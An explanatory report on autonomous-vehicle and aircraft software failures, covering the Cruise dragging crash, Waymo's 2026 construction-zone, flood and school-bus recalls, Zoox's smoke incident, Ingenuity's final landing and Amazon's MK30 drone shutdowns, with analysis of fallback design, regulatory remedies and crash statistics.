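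### How a frontal collision became a side collision

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains that the response depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The software first detected that contact had occurred. It then sorted the object into one of two groups (vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users) and counted anything unidentified as a vulnerable road user. Exponent notes that the missing label therefore made no difference to what followed. Finally, the software determined whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right from where the tracker had placed the object just before contact.

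The tracker wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car, because she was so low and so close to the front that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one. Instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered, the car made an "outermost lane stop", in which it moves to the edge of the road. The rule has some logic, because a person who has struck the side of a car is less likely to be in front of its wheels.

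The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in Cruise's map, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent identifies the misread collision as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite misreading the collision.

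The second movement lasted seven seconds. A camera on the left of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion, which made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the difference as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres (100 feet).

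### What an attentive driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop once they brake. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two collisions. Exponent appears to have added the two times together, which overstates the difficulty in the same way as the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. Exponent's own stopping calculation implies that a driver who saw the Nissan hit her had 2.1 seconds to start braking. The fastest drivers in the assumed range could therefore have stopped in time, but most could not.

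Exponent's conclusion about the second movement was much less favourable to Cruise. It found that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. This finding carries extra weight because Cruise had hired the consultancy. It also sets a modest standard for the software, because a driver who feels a bump does not need to know what is under the car to decide to get out and look.

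### Why the fallback failed too

Pulling over depends on perception, so it is not an independent second line of defence. The car needs perception to find a stopping place and a clear path to it, and Cruise's car also used perception to decide whether to pull over at all. The scene that had caused tracking errors before the impact therefore led to the wrong fallback after it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that perception misplaces the person in 1 of every 50 collisions with pedestrians. If a separate check then prevents the car from moving, and this check fails independently in 1 case out of 100, the car wrongly drives on in 1 of 5,000 collisions. If the check relies on the same misplaced position, the figure could be as high as 1 in 50. A safety case that assumed the two failures were independent would then understate the risk by a factor of up to 100.

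The failure also came at a moment when such errors are likely, because a frontal collision often leaves a person on the ground close to the car, where the car's body blocks the view of sensors mounted higher up. Cruise's staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through this particular crash, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". The throw from the Nissan was rare, but people can end up on the ground next to a robotaxi in other ways. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* describes a robotaxi that began to move in May 2025 after an e-scooter rider had fallen beside it.

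Designers can make a fallback more robust by having it rely on less information. If the rule had been to stay still after any contact with a possible person, the software would not have needed the position that it got wrong. Designers can also use evidence that does not depend on seeing the person. In San Francisco, the wheel-speed sensors provided such evidence, but only after the car had begun dragging her. The anti-lock brakes had already responded when the front wheel ran over her, about 1.6 seconds before the car set off again. That signal alone would be a poor detector, because hard braking can also trigger it, but it would have been more informative combined with a recorded collision and the sudden loss of a tracked pedestrian.

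### Stopping at once or pulling over

Engineers call the state that a fallback is meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman warns that this name is misleading, because the standard definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest possible risk.

Pulling over has advantages, because other vehicles can run into a car that is standing in a traffic lane, and the car can block ambulances and fire engines. Cruise had drawn public criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way quickly, though he has no direct evidence of the motive.

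Whether the car should move or stay in its lane depends on the chance that someone is under or against it. Let q be that probability, H the harm from moving if someone is there, and B the expected harm from staying in the lane. Moving also has other risks, so it is better only if q × H is less than B. After the crash in San Francisco, q was high because the software had just registered contact with a possible person, and B was low because the car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit. On a motorway, after a sensor fault without a collision, q would be close to zero and B much higher.

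Exponent's report reproduces Cruise's rules for malfunctions, which used both manoeuvres, depending on how much the car could still do. A car with reduced performance pulled over if it could still drive safely to the roadside. A car that had lost part of its main driving system slowed gradually and avoided places such as junctions. A car that had lost that system entirely stopped quickly in its lane. These rules responded to malfunctions, but in San Francisco all the equipment was working when the software misread the scene.

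The table applies the same reasoning to several situations. Its recommendations are the author's, based on Cruise's rules and Koopman's analysis.

| Situation | Safer response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person or an unidentified object | Stop and stay | The person may be where the sensors cannot detect them |
| A fault on a fast road, with no contact and a reliable view of the roadside | Pull over | A stationary car in a fast lane is at high risk of a rear collision |
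| A partial fault inside a junction | Move clear slowly, then stop | Traffic may arrive from several directions |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop in the lane | The car can no longer check the route to the roadside |

After a collision, a car can stop first and move later, once someone has checked that moving is safe. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He bases this on a single crash and does not compare injury rates for stopping in place and pulling over, but on this street a few more seconds of waiting would have added little risk from other traffic.

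A remote check also has limits. The operators received slightly delayed video, and a camera view may not show the ground under the car. If the connection fails, the car must stay where it is until someone arrives, which is a reason to have support staff nearby. Even then, moving the car may be wrong. Emergency crews in San Francisco asked Cruise not to move it while they freed the pedestrian.

### The recall and the regulators

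On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) suspended Cruise's permits for testing driverless cars and for its commercial driverless service. The department found that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. It also took the movement as a sign that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.

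Cruise then recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless units. The recall report describes a defect that extends beyond the San Francisco crash. After hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car might pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. The recall report does not explain how the new software locates a collision or decides when to move. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, Cruise's result is weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The recall covered only the response after a collision, not the failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian.

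In an earlier version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total by the time of the crash. If such collisions occur at random, on average once every r miles, the chance of at least one in m miles is 1 − e^(−m/r). For 5 million miles, that is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one. The crash fits the higher rate better, but one crash is not enough to establish the true rate.

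Cruise left the dragging out of two crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, which announced that the company had agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

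The regulator had also opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had stopped operating and no longer had driving software in use on public roads.

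## Driverless cars in 2026: roadworks, floods and smoke

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software mislabelled or lost track of one person. In several failures of driverless cars in 2026, the software instead misread a whole scene, or read it correctly and responded badly. Cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into closed freeway lanes and onto a flooded road. A car from its smaller competitor Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire.

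### Closed freeway lanes, from April to November

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September.

The main record of that spring's failures is the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal regulator, on 2 July. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars left an open lane, drove between the cones closing off the next lane, and continued among active roadworks. Waymo's safety committee also considered "other events" that the filing does not describe, so there may have been more than these 13 cases.

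The autumn entries led to a second recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, summarise Waymo's filing for that recall. The table combines their accounts with the July filing and California's order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a closed freeway zone in Phoenix |
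| 19 April | Five more cars do so in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has introduced new operating measures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install updated software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
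| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo limits where and when its cars may drive, to keep them away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides everywhere |
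| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 cars, its whole driverless fleet |

Press reports give a later date for the summer return to freeways. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported it on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also places it in July. The filing is the better source because Waymo submitted it on 2 July, a week after the return date it gives, so it cannot describe a return later that month. The accounts may also refer to different events, since the filing mentions "freeway operations" and the press reports mainly covered rides for the public. Waymo may have driven without passengers first, or reopened the freeways in stages.

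The 24 entries were clustered. Five of the cars in Phoenix made the same mistake on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. On 5 November, three cars drove into a single closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others until someone intervenes. The company could use the first entry at a site to steer the rest of the fleet away from it.

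California's order also cited an incident on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The highway patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them, and a Waymo tried to get past. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

### How cones, signs and an old map can conflict

Waymo said the spring entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For the Phoenix cars, the filing lists only the failure to recognise closures. For the Bay Area cars, it joins the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven entries each one explains.

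A line of cones is hard to recognise as a closure because it signals that a lane is closed without physically blocking it. If cones stand 20 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane, a car five metres long fits easily between them, and the road surface there is empty. A perception component can correctly report the position of each cone and the free space around it, yet miss that the lane is closed. Recognising the closure depends on seeing how the cones line up over 100 metres or more, and at 65 mph the car passes one every 0.7 seconds.

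However, the painted lines in the same scene may still lead into the closed lane, and a map made before the roadworks still shows it as open. In the consumer column *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Knutsson also notes that lanes, cones and signs change quickly in such places. Roadworks of this kind are a concept shift, like the lane closure in the first section.

The filing does not explain how Waymo's software weighs a map against a sign. A calculation with invented figures shows how a good map can lead software to disregard a real closure sign. Suppose one mapped ramp in 1,000 is closed on a given day, and the software detects 95 per cent of real closure signs but wrongly reports a sign at 0.5 per cent of open ramps. When it reports a sign, the probability that the ramp is closed is only 16 per cent, because open ramps are far more common. Software that acted on the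 more likely possibility would drive on. If it also detected cones across the ramp, with the same error rates and independently of the sign, the probability would rise to 97 per cent.

Advance notice has a similar effect. If a list of planned closures raised the starting probability to one half, the sign alone would bring it above 99 per cent. Waymo's remedy included operational changes of this kind, to better identify pre-planned construction zones. Such a list does not help with unannounced closures, such as a police traffic break.

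The second cause concerns the planner. Planners commonly assign a penalty to each possible movement and choose the one with the lowest penalty. In another invented example, staying in lane beside a merging lorry has a penalty of 5 units, because of the risk of a collision. Moving between the cones has a penalty of 2 units for leaving the lane, plus r × C, where r is the estimated probability that the lane is closed and C is the penalty the designers assigned to driving through roadworks at speed. The car moves into the closed lane whenever 2 + r × C is less than 5.

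With C set at 50, this happens only if r is below 6 per cent, so the software must have failed to recognise the closure. With C set at 2, the car enters even if the software is certain that the lane is closed. An observer would see the same movement in both cases, but better recognition would prevent only the first. (Braking in the original lane might have been cheaper than either choice, and the filing does not explain why the cars did not do that.)

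A passenger's account fits either cause. Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his Waymo drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" as they approached, and that there were signs and lights, and the car sped up. Merging traffic is a hazard that a planner might avoid, and it is common wherever a lane closes, so the two priorities are likely to conflict at roadworks.

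A driverless car needs to understand a freeway scene from much further away than a scene on a slower road. If the software takes half a second to respond and the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, it needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and 155 metres from 65 mph. At 155 metres, a cone occupies very few pixels. Freeways do have few pedestrians and no cross traffic, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) points out that many people expected them to be the easiest roads for driverless cars.

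### Water that the car detected and smoke that it may not have

In two other recalls of 2026, it is easier to separate perception from decision. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars.

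The perception component could not determine how deep the water was, which is hard to judge from the surface, but its warning gave the planner enough information to stop. Slowing down is sensible at a puddle, and at a possible flood it gives the software time to gather more evidence, but it does not keep the car out of deep water if the car then drives on regardless of that evidence. By the rule from the Tempe section, if driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 2 per cent.

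The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" but gives no reason. One possible reason is that designers may have set a higher threshold for stopping on fast roads, where a needless stop is more dangerous because the car may be hit from behind. That would be the same trade-off that led Uber to suppress braking and Cruise to pull over.

On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke from a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The smoke hid the emergency scene, and nobody had yet put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator, and firefighters coned off two of the three lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect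 and respond to heavy smoke". The company found no injuries and no similar event in its records.

Smoke is difficult mostly because of the dangers it can hide. A perception component that lists only solid objects may report the road ahead as free when its contents are unknown. The planner will then keep going, when it could have slowed down if the road had been reported as unknown. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), a letter to Zoox, similarly describes the consequence as a car entering an area of low visibility. The late, hard braking suggests that the software detected something once the car was close, but the filing does not identify what.

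Waymo's second recall of 19 November involved a failure that fits neither category well. In May, a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, the software had recognised the instruction but did not retain it while the officer was out of view. Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

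| Event | What the software registered | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | It did not recognise the closure signs | Perception |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May | Uncertain, since Waymo names both causes | Perception, decision or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November | It did not correctly recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, by Tiền Phong's account | Mainly perception |
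| Flooded road, April | It detected water that might be impassable | Decision |
| Smoke at a fire, June | It may not have detected the smoke | Perception |
| Police officer directing traffic, May | It recognised the signal to stop, then discarded it | Memory |

These labels come from the companies' own descriptions, and the boundary between them depends partly on how engineers divide the software. Failing to recognize a closed lane is a perception failure if the perception component is meant to output lane closures, but a decision failure if it outputs only cones and the planner has to infer the closure. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because more training images of floods would have done little for a car that had already detected the water.

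Zoox's fire was one of many such scenes. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to driverless-car companies that the agency had recorded multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Narrowing the operating conditions while engineers work on a fix

In each of these recalls except the one over police signals, the company's interim response was to narrow its cars' operational design domain (ODD) by restricting where they could drive. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in response to the roadworks problem. Zoox strengthened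 its measures to keep cars away from active fires.

A restriction of this kind is quicker to introduce than new software, because a company can apply it to every car within hours without first improving the perception component. But it works only if the company or the car can tell where it applies. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map and do not move, but keeping cars out of closed lanes is much harder, since a car that could reliably identify those lanes would not need the restriction.

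On 6 November, Waymo adjusted its operating conditions to make entries into closed lanes less likely, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The company added further restrictions over the next two days, and by 11 November its interim remedy covered the whole fleet. Taking the cars off freeways altogether prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes.

The flood restrictions, whose boundary depended on forecasts and local knowledge, also seem to have been insufficient. CBS News reports that in May, after the April measures, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of the May events may have fallen outside the April recall, which covered only faster roads, but the company still had to replace a selective limit with a much broader one.

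Officials can also set an electronic boundary for driverless cars. California revised its rules for these cars on 28 April 2026, in what a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that driverless cars may not enter an area that officials have closed to them during a public safety incident, and that cars already inside must leave. A car can obey such a boundary without recognising smoke, but it would still have to cope with the first minutes of a fire, before officials have set one. The Zoox robotaxi arrived before any cones had been put out.

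Narrowing the ODD to exclude freeways makes trips take longer and some routes impractical. The cars also cover more of their miles on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists, so a restriction that protects road workers could slightly raise the risk to other people. The size of that effect depends on how safe the cars are on ordinary streets, which is the subject of Waymo's best-known safety claims.

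### Waymo's crash rates and what they leave out

Waymo reports that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. In December 2025, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gave the company's figures as 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo had data from 170 million driverless miles by spring 2026 and calculated that over those miles it was 13 times as safe as human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which is the same 92 per cent reduction expressed as a ratio. Rivers mentions a more recent company claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

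Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result, collected the data and made the comparison. Any such comparison also depends on the human drivers and roads used as the benchmark. But 170 million miles is a large sample, and the recalls don't contradict the claim that the cars crash less often on average. The cars can have a good average record and still fail repeatedly at roadworks, for several reasons.

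The crash rate leaves out entries into closed lanes that do not end in a crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, so none of the 11 affects the rate. The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring. Even if each entry had an alarming one in 20 chance of injuring a worker, the chance of 11 entries without an injury would still be 57 per cent.

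The failures are also rare relative to the number of trips. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or roughly 15 million between the first entry in April and the last in November, so the 24 known entries amount to about one in 600,000 trips. But most trips never go near a closed freeway lane, so it would be more informative to divide the entries by the number of closures the cars encountered. The failure rate would be one in ten if they encountered 240 closures and one in a thousand if they encountered 24,000. Neither the July filing nor the accounts of the November one include the number of closures encountered.

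Even a severe weakness that does cause crashes can disappear in an average. Take a fleet that has 95 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in ordinary traffic but 100 times as many at lane closures, and suppose that one of its miles in 10,000 is at a closure. If the human crash rate is 1 in both settings, the fleet's overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.06

The company could correctly advertise 94 per cent fewer crashes. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any dangerous scene that is too rare to change the total much.

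Waymo opened freeways to robotaxi passengers only in November 2025, so most of the 170 million miles were presumably on city streets. A safety record from one set of conditions is limited evidence of safety in another, even when the company, the cars and much of the software are the same.

Finally, the average combines risks to different people. Waymo's cars may make passengers, pedestrians and other drivers safer while creating a new danger for the small group who work on freeways at night. A regulator could accept the company's overall figures and still conclude that the cars should stay away from those workers until the problem is solved.

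### The evidence behind the first remedy

In the version of its roadworks filing that NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo briefly described its software remedy as improvements to avoid construction zones and to detect when a car is inside one. According to the more detailed amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones, and remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one.

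This design is sensible in theory. It addresses both causes that Waymo named, and its rule for slowing down does not require certainty. In the closed-ramp example, a 16 per cent chance of a closure would be too low for the software to conclude that the ramp was closed, but high enough to give it ample reason to slow down.

The filing describes what the software is meant to do but gives no test results, no count of closures that the updated cars handled correctly and no estimate of how often they would still fail. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later. It may have tested the software thoroughly before then, but outsiders cannot tell from the filing.

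After the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to submit an amended report describing the remedy, which the company had not yet developed. NHTSA did not ask for proof that the remedy would work. A description may be nearly enough for a faulty mechanical part, because engineers can inspect the replacement. But a claim that software recognizes roadworks better is statistical, and a description cannot establish it.

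The update may well have helped. Before the May pause, Waymo's cars had entered closed zones on three dates in just over five weeks. The November recall covers entries from 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned to freeways. If no cars entered closed zones in between, the update probably made entries less frequent. But the cars seem to have returned gradually, and it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the software without knowing how many closures they met in the summer. Waymo was also expanding its service at the time, which would have brought its cars to new closures.

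The autumn scenes may have differed from the spring ones. Waymo attributes the later entries to "unusual circumstances", and they included lanes closed by patrol cars and work vehicles as well as by cones. An update that would have prevented all 13 spring entries could still fail to prevent the autumn ones.

A dispute over school buses followed a similar course. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drive off before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In November 2025, Topka emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it had implemented an appropriate fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo updated the software that month, but the district counted at least five violations after the company told it about a fix, according to BGR. A year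 later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times.

Better evidence that a roadworks fix works would start with replaying the known failures in simulation. The new software has to pass, but passing shows little about how it would handle other scenes, as with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash. A more demanding test would use closures the development team had never worked with, at night and in rain, with missing cones, misleading road markings and traffic merging from the side. The merging traffic is essential because the second cause appears only when the car must respond to another hazard and the closure at once.

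Supervised driving could then supply the missing figure, the total number of closures the cars encounter. Highway agencies know in advance where many closures will be, so Waymo could send cars with trained drivers past them and record how many the software recognised, from what distance, and how often the driver had to take over. Waymo would also need to count false alarms, since slowing sharply on an open freeway for a closure that isn't there is dangerous. The number of closures the cars must pass without a failure depends on the failure rate Waymo wants to claim.

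### What California requires before the cars return

The order of 11 November changed Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

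The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. The company has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. A car that detects a closure but drives in anyway would not meet this requirement. The department will review the evidence and decide whether freeway driving can resume.

This is a stricter condition than the federal recall imposed in June, because Waymo must now persuade a regulator before it returns. But the DMV has not publicly set a number of closures the cars must handle correctly, a maximum failure rate or a requirement for independent testing. If it accepted a description of new software and a replay of the November incidents as proof, the second remedy would have little more evidence behind it than the first did.

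Waymo can continue to gather evidence while its driverless freeway rides are suspended. It told the Associated Press that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). NHTSA aims to complete broader competency standards for driverless cars before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. On 30 November, Waymo's robotaxis were still off the freeways, and the company was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes.

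## Aircraft that misjudged the ground: NASA's Ingenuity and Amazon's delivery drones

In the road accidents in the previous sections, software misread people, lanes, water or smoke. A robot also has to estimate its own height and speed, and an error in either can crash an aircraft even if its software labels every object correctly. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter broke its rotor blades on Mars in January 2024 after its navigation software could no longer measure its speed over smooth sand. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their motors high above a test range in Oregon because their software had wrongly registered a landing.

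### How a downward camera measures speed

Signals between Earth and Mars take at least five minutes, so nobody could steer Ingenuity in flight. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025), its software used *dead reckoning*, which starts from the last estimate of position and velocity and adds the movement that accelerometers and gyroscopes have measured since. Small measurement errors accumulate quickly, so the software corrected its estimate with an altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, and a camera, which took 30 images a second. It combined the measurements in a Kalman filter, the method the hospital robot in the first section uses to track people.

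The camera pointed straight down and took greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, as *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) describes. The software picked out *features*, small patches that differ clearly from their surroundings, such as a pebble and its shadow, and looked for the same patches in later images. When the helicopter moves forward, the features move backward in the image. In simplified form, the speed over flat ground is

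v = h s r / f

where h is the height, s is the number of pixels by which the features shift between two images, r is the number of images per second, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With an assumed focal length of 300 pixels, a height of 12 metres and 30 images a second, a shift of one pixel corresponds to 1.2 metres per second.

The formula needs the height because a slow movement close to the ground can shift the image as much as a fast one higher up. *RaD-VIO* (2018) presents a similar method for small drones on Earth that measures the height with a laser rangefinder. Tilting also shifts the image. In the example, a tilt of a fifth of a degree moves the features by one pixel, so the software has to subtract the effect of rotation before calculating speed.

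This method works best on ground that is textured and flat. On even sand, neighboring patches look alike, so the software cannot identify which one appeared in an earlier image. The straight crest of a sand ripple is only slightly more useful. Patches along the crest look alike, so the software can detect movement across it but not along it.

Uneven ground causes a different error, because the formula assumes all the features are at the measured distance. If the altimeter measures 2 metres to the top of a ripple while most features lie 2.5 metres below the camera, the calculated speed is 20 per cent too low. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which proposes a navigation method for a larger Mars helicopter, notes that Ingenuity's system assumed flat terrain.

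### Ingenuity's last landing

NASA designed the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five test flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground, but it flew for almost three years. By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, it had reached a part of Jezero Crater filled with steep, smooth sand ripples. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Ingenuity, worked with the aircraft company AeroVironment to investigate the accident on that flight. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) summarises their findings.

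The flight was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

JPL does not give the size of the velocity error, but a rough calculation shows how fast such an error can grow without a camera. If the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, its estimate of the sideways part of the rotors' lift is also wrong. In Martian gravity, this creates an error of about 0.065 metres per second squared in the estimated sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, the estimated speed is wrong by almost 0.8 metres per second.

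The flight controller acts on the estimate, so an error in the estimate causes real movement. Before touchdown, the controller tries to bring the sideways speed to zero. If the helicopter is hovering in place but the software estimates that it is drifting east, the controller pushes it west until the estimated drift is zero, which leaves the helicopter actually moving west.

Photographs taken after the flight indicate that Ingenuity landed at high horizontal speed. In the scenario that JPL considers most likely, it hit the slope of a ripple hard, then pitched and rolled. The sudden tilt overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotors then vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off, and they drew so much power that communications were lost.

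The investigators had flight data and photographs but could not examine the wreckage by hand. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data. SpaceNews quotes him as naming "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes" as the root cause. The loss of features is well supported because the helicopter transmitted data that recorded it. The slopes' contribution to the navigation error and the exact order in which parts broke are less certain.

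Ingenuity had already photographed this kind of rippled terrain on Flight 70, four weeks earlier, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends*. But 71 flights without a crash could easily have made the risk look small. A common statistical rule is that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 71 flights, that limit is about 4 per cent per flight. The rule applies only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and far fewer than 71 flights had been over smooth ripples.

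It was still reasonable to keep flying Ingenuity, an experimental aircraft that had far outlasted its planned mission and could not hurt anyone. A helicopter also has fewer fallback manoeuvres than a car. Ingenuity had to land somewhere, and it most needed an accurate speed estimate while landing.

### Two drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 has six propellers, takes off vertically and then cruises like a plane. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and returned to its landing pad. At a height of 66 metres, it cut power to its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that Claims Journal republished as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres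 takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph.

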